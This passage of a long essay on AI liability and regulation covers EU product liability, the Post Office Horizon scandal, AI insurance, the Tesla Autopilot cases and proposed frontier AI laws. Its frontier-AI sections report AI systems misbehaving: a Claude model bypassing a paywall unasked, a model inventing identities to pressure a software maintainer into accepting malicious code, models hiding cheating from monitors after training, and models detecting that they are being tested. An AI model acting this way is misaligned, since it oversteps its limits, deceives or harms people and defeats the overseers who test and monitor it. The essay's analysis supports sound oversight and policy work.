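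The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance by showing that asthmatics with low scores did as well as the model predicted. Article 11 also gives it several defences. The most important for learned models is that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The published research on asthma would defeat that defence here, but it might succeed if the model had learned something that no known test could reveal. For software that the developer still controls, the relevant knowledge includes what people learned after the sale. Countries may remove this defence in certain cases.

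A developer can be liable for a defect introduced by a later update if it controlled that update, and it can't limit its liability to the patient by contract. Under Article 13, a mistake by someone else, such as the doctor, does not reduce what the developer owes the family. Tesla owes only a third of the compensation in *Benavides* because the jury blamed the driver for the rest, but a European court could make a manufacturer pay all of it and leave the manufacturer to pursue the driver.

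The Directive does not make doctors or hospitals liable for using a defective model, so the family would have to sue them under national law. But a hospital can become a manufacturer if it builds its own model or substantially modifies someone else's without the developer's consent. Refitting a model to a hospital's own patients is often good medical practice, but the hospital should get the developer's consent first.

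The Directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. It doesn't cover other financial losses, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes in the case of AI agents. An applicant who loses a house purchase because of a credit model's error can't get compensation under it.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025. If a country is late, the family can't rely on the Directive alone against a private developer, because a directive binds governments. Judges would have to interpret the country's existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can.

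### The directive that the Commission withdrew

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and presume that a defendant's fault led to the system's output. This would have helped the patient's family against the hospital and, in some countries, people who lost money. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

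*Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament argued about AI liability on 22 October 2026. Socialists and Greens want a new liability law. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, answered that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. But the AI Act gives injured people no right to compensation.

Liability rules also leave a gap for harm during testing. Under the product liability rules, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it never put the product on the market or into service. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses who should be responsible for such harm after recent incidents with AI agents.

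### England's presumption that computers work

English criminal courts, by contrast, presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it may not have been. If there is such evidence, the prosecution has to prove that it was, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended dropping this rule, and Parliament later repealed it.

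This rule contributed to the Post Office scandal. Horizon, the accounting software that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office, showed money missing from branches, and courts convicted subpostmasters, who ran the branches, of theft, fraud and false accounting. To challenge the figures, the subpostmasters needed evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the technical records. People had written Horizon's code, so experts could have examined it. As with Robodebt, the software was opaque to its victims mainly because others controlled the information.

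Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, counts more than 900 Post Office-related convictions from 1999 to 2015, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years, a rise from about eight a year to more than 50. Individual defendants could not see this increase. It should have prompted someone to check the software, although the Post Office could have claimed that better software was catching more thieves.

Civil courts dropped their own rule on computer evidence in 1995 without adopting a presumption in its place. In 2019 the High Court found in a civil case that bugs in Horizon could have caused false shortfalls. The 555 claimants settled for £57.75 million, most of which went to lawyers and litigation funders. Parliament quashed the convictions in bulk in May 2024.

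In early 2025, the government asked for views on changing the presumption on computer evidence. It suggested that reform should cover evidence generated by software, including AI, but not material that a device merely records, such as photographs. The campaign group JUSTICE then supported an amendment setting conditions for admitting computer evidence (JUSTICE's *Victims and Courts Bill*). The presumption was still in force in March 2026, when Lord Beamish complained that the government had put the issue in the "too hard to deal with" category (Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026)). A minister, Lord Stockwood, has said that work is under way to bring the matter to a "logical conclusion" (Global Relay's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*).

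Restoring the pre-2000 rule would do little about learned models, because the rule concerned whether the computer was operating properly. A fraud detector that learned to flag honest people is operating as it was trained to. A defendant would need to know how often the detector is wrong about people in a similar position.

### Insurers start to exclude AI

Liability insurers pay many of these claims, and some have begun to limit their exposure. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for almost any use of AI, for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. Verisk's wording concerns systems that create content or responses. It might exclude a language model that writes "safe to go home", but it does not clearly exclude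 a network that outputs a risk score, and a hospital may not learn whether the exclusion applies to its model until someone sues.

Insurers are particularly worried about many claims at once. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a 1% chance of a million-dollar claim each year. If their errors are unrelated, an insurer should expect about ten claims a year and will rarely see more than 20. If they all use the same model and it fails everywhere together, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and a billion dollars in the other. The average cost is $10 million a year in both cases, but in the second the insurer has to be able to cover a billion dollars of claims in a single year.

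In 2025, other insurers, at Lloyd's of London, began to back a policy from the start-up Armilla, which tests a model first and covers losses if its performance later falls below an agreed level. This kind of insurance could encourage safer models through lower premiums. The insurance would not help with the triage model's error if Armilla tested the model on records in which asthmatics had received prompt care, because the model would look accurate.

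### Does liability lead to safer models?

The argument for liability is that a company will spend money to prevent the harm its model causes if it has to pay for that harm. Suppose an error in a triage model kills 14 patients, each successful claim costs the developer a million dollars, and fixing the error costs five million. If every family wins, the developer saves nine million by fixing the error. If only one family in five wins, the developer expects to pay 2.8 million, so leaving the error in is cheaper. Fixing it saves money only if more than five of the 14 families win.

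Opacity lowers that percentage. If a readable model subtracts points for asthma, the family has excellent evidence, while a network with the same fault might leave them with only a score and a suspicion that it was wrong. Ordinary liability can therefore favour the opaque model. The EU's presumptions favour the readable one, because a developer that can show how its model treated the patient can more easily rebut them. This is the best argument for the Directive, though no court has applied it yet.

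Punitive damages can make up for injuries a company never pays for. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued in 1998 that if a company pays for only one injury in five, it should pay five times the damage for that one. Tesla's total bill in *Benavides* is about 5.7 times its share of the compensation, which would be right under that rule if roughly one such injury in six led to payment. The Washington Legal Foundation's limit would be right if one in two did. Nobody knows the true proportion, and the jury was not asked to estimate it. The foundation also argues that large punitive awards discourage companies from developing technology that makes cars safer. That concern is fair if drivers with such systems crash less, but the plaintiffs criticised where Tesla allowed Autopilot and how it monitored drivers, and Tesla could have changed both without dropping the feature.

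Lawsuits are also slow. The *Benavides* verdict came more than six years after the crash, and by then Tesla had replaced much of its driving software with a single neural network. Regulators acted sooner, but still slowly. In December 2023, under pressure from NHTSA, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's checks on driver attention.

Outsiders learned little from most of the earlier cases against Tesla. The company won two trials and settled at least four other cases before trial, Thadani and Siddiqui report. It also tried to settle *Benavides* and turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reports that the company settled another case over a death in September 2026. A settlement still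 costs the company money, so it can deter. But if the terms and evidence stay confidential, other carmakers and regulators can't learn what went wrong.

A company that has run out of money can't pay a large damages award or be deterred by one. PAPNET's maker was bankrupt within four years of the system's approval, so a woman whose cancer it had missed might have had nobody to sue by the time she found out. The EU lets countries set up compensation schemes for such cases but doesn't require them. Compulsory insurance would do more for victims, if insurers were willing to sell it.

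Liability is least effective against harm that nobody traces to a model. A cardholder can spot a strange charge, but the Black patients in Obermeyer and colleagues' study had no similar sign of an error. A patient whom the software ranked too low for extra care would not have received a call from a nurse, and even one who later became seriously ill would have had no reason to suspect that a score was involved.

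## Which of these controls carry over to frontier AI

The software in Obermeyer and colleagues' study had one job, so researchers who suspected it could compare patients with the same score. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, has no single job. One model may explain fractions to a child, write software for a bank and work alone for hours as an agent, a program that takes actions such as running code or sending messages. The controls in the earlier industries relied on five conditions:

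| Condition | Where it held | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| The model has a fixed task | PAPNET only ranked pictures of cells | Tesla's drivers used Autopilot on roads it was not meant for |
| People soon learn whether the output was right | Cardholders dispute false charges within a month or two | Banks rarely learn which customers launder money |
| Whoever controls the model bears the losses | Card issuers pay for most missed fraud | The Dutch benefits office reclaimed money from families |
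| Something safe can take over | Google could return to its old cooling rules | Drivers with nothing to do for an hour may not be ready |
| An examiner is entitled to look inside | Bank supervisors can demand a model's records | Subpostmasters could not get Horizon's |

### Testing frontier models against the five conditions

Testing on past cases can carry over when a frontier model has a fixed task. For example, a hospital that uses one version of a model, with one unchanging instruction, to turn discharge letters into billing codes can test it on 2,000 old letters, much as laboratories tested PAPNET on old smears. The developer can't test every use this way, because customers keep finding new ones and an agent may extend its own task. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists an incident in which Anthropic's model Claude, during an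 internal statistics project at the company, got round a paywall to fetch Georgia's vote counts, though nobody had asked it to.

Some AI outputs are easier to check than others. A proof-checking program can confirm a formal mathematical proof within minutes, no matter which model wrote it. Software is harder to check because code can pass every test and still contain a security hole that an attacker finds two years later. With advice on a company's strategy, it may never become clear whether the advice was good.

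Liability can place a small loss on the company responsible, but not all of a catastrophic one. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal made the airline pay a passenger about 800 Canadian dollars because its chatbot had described the refund policy wrongly. The airline had chosen the chatbot and could fix it, so it made sense for the airline to bear the loss. Suppose instead that a developer worth $500 billion has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, but the developer can lose only what it owns, so its own expected loss is $0.5 billion. It would save money by refusing a safeguard that cost $1 billion a year and removed the risk entirely. Neither punitive damages nor the easier rules of proof in the EU's Directive 2024/2853 can make a company pay more than it has.

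A working fallback exists wherever people can still do the job or undo the result. A programmer can restore yesterday's version of the code, and a customer-service bot can pass a caller to a person. But nobody can recall a message that an agent has sent, or a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A simple limiting layer like the one on Google's cooling system could stop an agent from spending more than $100, but it couldn't check whether the agent is deceiving someone.

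The right to inspect frontier AI developers depends mostly on the country. The EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, can inspect companies remotely and on site, and a July amendment clarified those powers, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). In the United States, the bank guidance that the Federal Reserve and other agencies issued in April excludes generative AI, and outside evaluators enter developers' offices by invitation.

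### Whether a model's own reasons are true

Unlike credit models, frontier models can explain their answers in plain English. Most now write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. If this text faithfully described how the model reached its answer, a duty to give reasons would be easier to meet for a frontier model than for a set of decision trees.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They asked models multiple-choice questions twice, adding a hint the second time, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently caused the switch, so an honest account would have mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1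 39%. The researchers also trained models on tasks with a loophole that earned full marks for wrong answers. The models learned to use the loophole in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six tasks they mentioned it in fewer than 2%.

However, a model can easily use a hint without thinking about it, which makes these tests unusually hard to pass. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, repeated the experiment with hints that took work to decode, and reported in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that the reasoning almost always revealed them. A model may have to write out its reasoning to plan something complicated, and a monitor can read what it writes. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a monitor caught about 95% of a model's cheating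 on programming tasks when it could read the reasoning, compared with about 60% when it saw only the actions.

The same team then penalised the model whenever its reasoning mentioned cheating. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. In lending, careful developers fixed a model when the reasons it gave looked absurd. Developers of a language model can instead train it to give better-looking reasons, which may not change how it makes decisions. A regulator who required presentable reasoning could therefore lead developers to remove a useful warning sign.

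A model's stated views are also an unreliable guide to what it will do. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project into accepting malicious code, as Bot Mutiny also notes. The institute replayed the scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would do harm, but it attacked no less often when it learned that the target was a real, unconnected person.

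Interpretability research tries to avoid relying on the model's own account by tracing the calculation inside it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the rough size of the sum and another computed its last digit, which together gave 95. Asked how it had done the sum, the model described the textbook method of carrying the one. Tracing had exposed a false explanation that nobody could have caught from the outside. But the team wrote that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Analysing a prompt of a few dozen words could also take hours, while a bank agent may read several thousand pages in an afternoon.

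For narrow decisions, a company can test what drove the model's answer by rerunning the case with one fact changed, without relying on the model's written reasoning or internals. Suppose a lender uses a language model to read loan applications. The model's answer varies between runs, so the lender runs one refused file 100 times and gets 30 approvals. Changing card use from 80% to 50% raises that to 75, while lengthening the applicant's time at the same address raises it only to 35. Card use better explains the refusal, whatever reason the model wrote. This works because the file is short and the question is always the same. In a twelve-hour job by an agent, changing one early search result may change everything that follows, and no single fact would stand out as the reason.

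### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The closest equivalent to a bank-style validation of a frontier developer was METR's review of Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. METR sent the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to find out whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If models help to build their successors, the company's abilities may grow faster than its safeguards. METR's staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal figures on training, headcount and benchmark scores, including scores for unreleased models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had announced "employee-like access" for METR, and Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the access went beyond what METR had expected. METR was not given the chance to try the unreleased models and did not ask for it.

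Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times as fast. One basis for the estimate was a score combining many benchmarks, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding other companies' models gave 1.4 (see also Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

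METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace really doubled, this implies that it would have been about 1.2 times the old pace without AI. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. That is compatible with a doubled pace, because making just over half of a process 12 times faster and leaving the rest alone doubles its overall speed. But METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, with good reason. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey with too few people and too coarse questions, and had judged that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion.

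Bank supervisors ask whether a validator has skill, independence and standing. METR had the skill. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's contribution. METR also acknowledged that companies could deny it access in future if it criticised the redactions. Bank examiners don't have this worry because banks can't refuse their visits.

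Standing was the weakest point. METR could not hold back a model, and midway through the work Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. Still, there are signs that such reviews have some effect. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but thought that Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It cited its expectations of future models as the basis and did not credit METR. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, also spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found gaps. OpenAI says it has patched the gaps that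 affected the working system, but METR has not verified this.

Readers can check very little of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. That is a better reason for secrecy than Epic had for its sepsis formula, since faster progress elsewhere is part of the danger under study. But secrecy also serves Anthropic's own interests, because it competes with those developers.

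An outsider who recalculated one row of JPMorgan's spreadsheet would have found the error in its risk model, but because of the redactions, nobody outside Anthropic and METR can do the equivalent here. Small differences in wording mattered too. In its public report in August, Anthropic put the acceleration at "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and conceded that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and say what kinds. For a lighter review in October, Anthropic could have vetoed publication altogether, although it redacted nothing (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

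In the Austrian credit case, Europe's highest court required a company to show its secrets to an authority or a court rather than publish them. A public examiner bound by confidentiality could read METR's full version in the same way. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's task force on what it calls super intelligence has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. The deadline gives more companies an auditor, but auditors will have little leverage if the companies choose what to show them.

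### Approval before release

Three bills before the US Congress would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous frontier models. The bills would not override stronger state laws. None had become law by early December 2026.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
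| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Release | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a model | Each advanced model needs approval | Models must meet government standards, and the government can block them |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, the strongest. It is also the only one with a Republican sponsor, Maloy. It would let the government limit how fast a company's models gain capability, require meaningful human oversight of AI research, and hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also lists civil penalties and emergency powers against models that pose a serious and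 immediate danger.

Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If Anthropic kept improving its models at twice the old pace, they would improve in that time by about as much as they used to in three years.

The draft would have evaluators test models before internal deployment as well as before release. PAPNET could miss a cancer only once it was in use, so the FDA could safely wait to review it until the company wanted to sell it. But an AI agent with access to its developer's computers can do damage, or help build the next model, months before release.

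Approval of a frontier model would also have to cover more uses than the FDA's approval of PAPNET, which covered one. The company chose PAPNET's test cases for that use, but a frontier model's tests can cover only a sample of what people will ask of it, and the model may detect that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. In its 2026 replay, the UK institute found that newer Claude models attacked less than Mythos 5, but their outputs more often stated that they were in a test, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

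The effect on a safety test is easy to calculate. About 3/p trials without a failure are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that a model fails less often than p. If the model recognises a share r of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, only the rest are informative, and the number rises to

n ≈ 3 / (p × (1 − r))

To rule out a rate of one harmful act per 1,000 tasks, an evaluator needs 3,000 clean trials if the model recognises no tests, and 30,000 if it recognises 90% of them. If it recognises all of them, no number of trials is enough. The evaluator doesn't know what share the model recognises, because it can recognise a test without writing that down.

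The burden of proof may matter more than the number of trials. Under the MONITOR Act, as under the FDA's rules, a developer can't release a model without approval. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic has shown lawmakers. It puts the burden on the government, which could block only models that posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than a billion dollars in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from the developer's control. Registered evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a risk, and developers could pay the evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result.

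Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's proposals, which the company calls sensible policies, could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. A high threshold for blocking a model protects developers from officials who might act for political reasons, but an evaluator who can't establish what a model would do outside the test will seldom be able to prove that a disaster is imminent.

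A developer can also release a model in stages, starting with a few trusted customers, and withdraw it if something goes wrong. This carries over well to models that run on the developer's own computers, but not to models that people download. Staged release also reveals only the problems that the first customers happen to encounter.

### Disclosure in California, New York and Brussels

The laws passed so far are much less strict than an approval requirement. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act mainly require developers of the largest models to describe how they manage risks and to report serious incidents.

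| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

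SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new model before release. They must also send the state's emergency office summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and may not punish employees who raise safety concerns. Each company writes its own framework, so a company that commits to very little can comply by meeting those commitments.

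*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends this design. Lawmakers who act early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may expose people to harm that the law could have prevented. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence for better laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to SB 53.

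It is unclear whether California can verify what the companies tell it. Ziosi writes that the state still has to build its capacity for evaluation, make sure it hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. Capable people are also scarce. Of the report's writers and advisers, one now works for Anthropic, one for OpenAI and one for the California emergency office that receives the incident reports.

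The EU's AI Act requires all developers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of the training data. It places further duties on developers of models that the EU considers a systemic risk, a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. These developers must test their models, including by deliberate attack, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how to comply, and its safety chapter calls for outside evaluators in most cases. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta refused to sign, but both remain bound by the Act.

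Neither California nor the European Commission appears to have announced a penalty under these rules by early December 2026, and New York's law has not yet taken effect. In the best-known complaint so far, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards required by a framework that the company had written and could rewrite. OpenAI disputed this reading, saying the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods.

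Even a successful case under SB 53 would cost the smallest company subject to the full duties 0.2% of its yearly revenue per violation. The law probably helps regulators and evaluators most, because they can compare a company's promises with its conduct. Hospital buyers could have used the model cards that ONC is abolishing in much the same way. Disclosure does less for others, such as patients, who can't choose which frontier model their hospital's supplier builds into its software.

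### What regulators could insist on

People who want developers to understand a model before anyone deploys it can cite the pneumonia network, which had probably learned an error about asthma that no test on past patients would have exposed. If a frontier model had learned to behave well only when observed, tests would also miss the problem, and it could do far more harm.

The Pittsburgh team could fall back on logistic regression, but nobody has a readable model that can write software. Tracing methods explain a quarter of short prompts, so a strict duty to understand the whole model would amount to a ban. A narrower duty might be workable, such as having to show from a model's internals that it isn't hiding knowledge of a test. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set 2027 as the target for interpretability that can reliably detect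 most problems in a model.

Card fraud detection and Waymo both support relying on tests and incident reports rather than on understanding the model. Falcon's customers never understood its weights, but they counted the frauds it missed and replaced it when it got worse. Alex John London makes the same point about medicine with the example of aspirin, which doctors prescribed long before they knew how it worked. This is a good approach for most of what frontier models do, such as drafting, translating and fixing code, because mistakes are frequent, small and visible. But it only works if people can survive the mistakes they learn from. Card issuers could absorb thousands of frauds a year, whereas a society can't learn from a series of engineered pandemics. A clean record is also weaker evidence if the model can detect when it is being monitored.

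Outside access helps with some of that. The Michigan team found the first Epic model's faults because their hospital held both the model's scores and the patients' records. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much access helps in auditing a language model. They secretly trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers, then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine its weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question it, failed. Four teams is a small sample, and they knew there was something to find, but the result fits Schiff's argument in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that companies should have to let in truly independent monitors.

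Full access and the authority to reject a model don't guarantee a sound review. JPMorgan's reviewers had both in the London Whale case and approved the faulty model anyway. An auditor whom the developer pays and can replace will feel more pressure to approve a model than they did. Government evaluators, as in the SAFE AI Act, would depend less on the companies, provided the government could hire enough people who understand the models.

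The case for limiting capability until developers can show adequate safeguards comes from process control. Plant engineers kept software out of shutdown systems until they had a method for showing that it was safe, and accepted it once IEC 61508 gave them one. TR 5469 takes a similar approach to AI whose risks no known method can reduce. Neither approach requires proof that an accident is coming. Limiting capability is the only one of the positions that still works if the first serious failure leaves no chance to recover, so it is the natural choice for harm that no compensation could repair.

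Unlike the pressure in a vessel, however, AI capability has no measure that everyone accepts. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which developers could pass only by showing adequate safeguards. They suggested measuring capability by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Stopping also carries a different risk. A plant owner who shuts down loses some production, but a developer that stops alone may lose its market to one that doesn't, so a limit would have to bind every developer, including those in other countries. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes a bill that contains the strictest version, a permanent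 ban on superintelligence, and would create a cabinet department to police the industry.

Finally, regulators could control how people use the models rather than the models themselves, as credit law and the FDA already do. A language model needs little supervision to draft letters but a great deal to prescribe drugs or start payments. Bank and medical regulators already know what a good outcome is in their fields, and a small company with a harmless product avoids rules designed for dangerous ones. Nothing about how frontier models behave makes this approach obsolete for a hospital's billing codes or a lender's refusals.

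Regulating by use works less well when one fault affects every use at once, since a thousand hospitals could each find the same error and only the developer could correct it. It also assumes that someone declares the use. A criminal won't declare a planned cyberattack, and an agent may find a use that nobody intended. A regulator of uses would probably have had no reason to inspect the statistics project in which Claude bypassed the paywall, because counting votes from public data is not a risky use.
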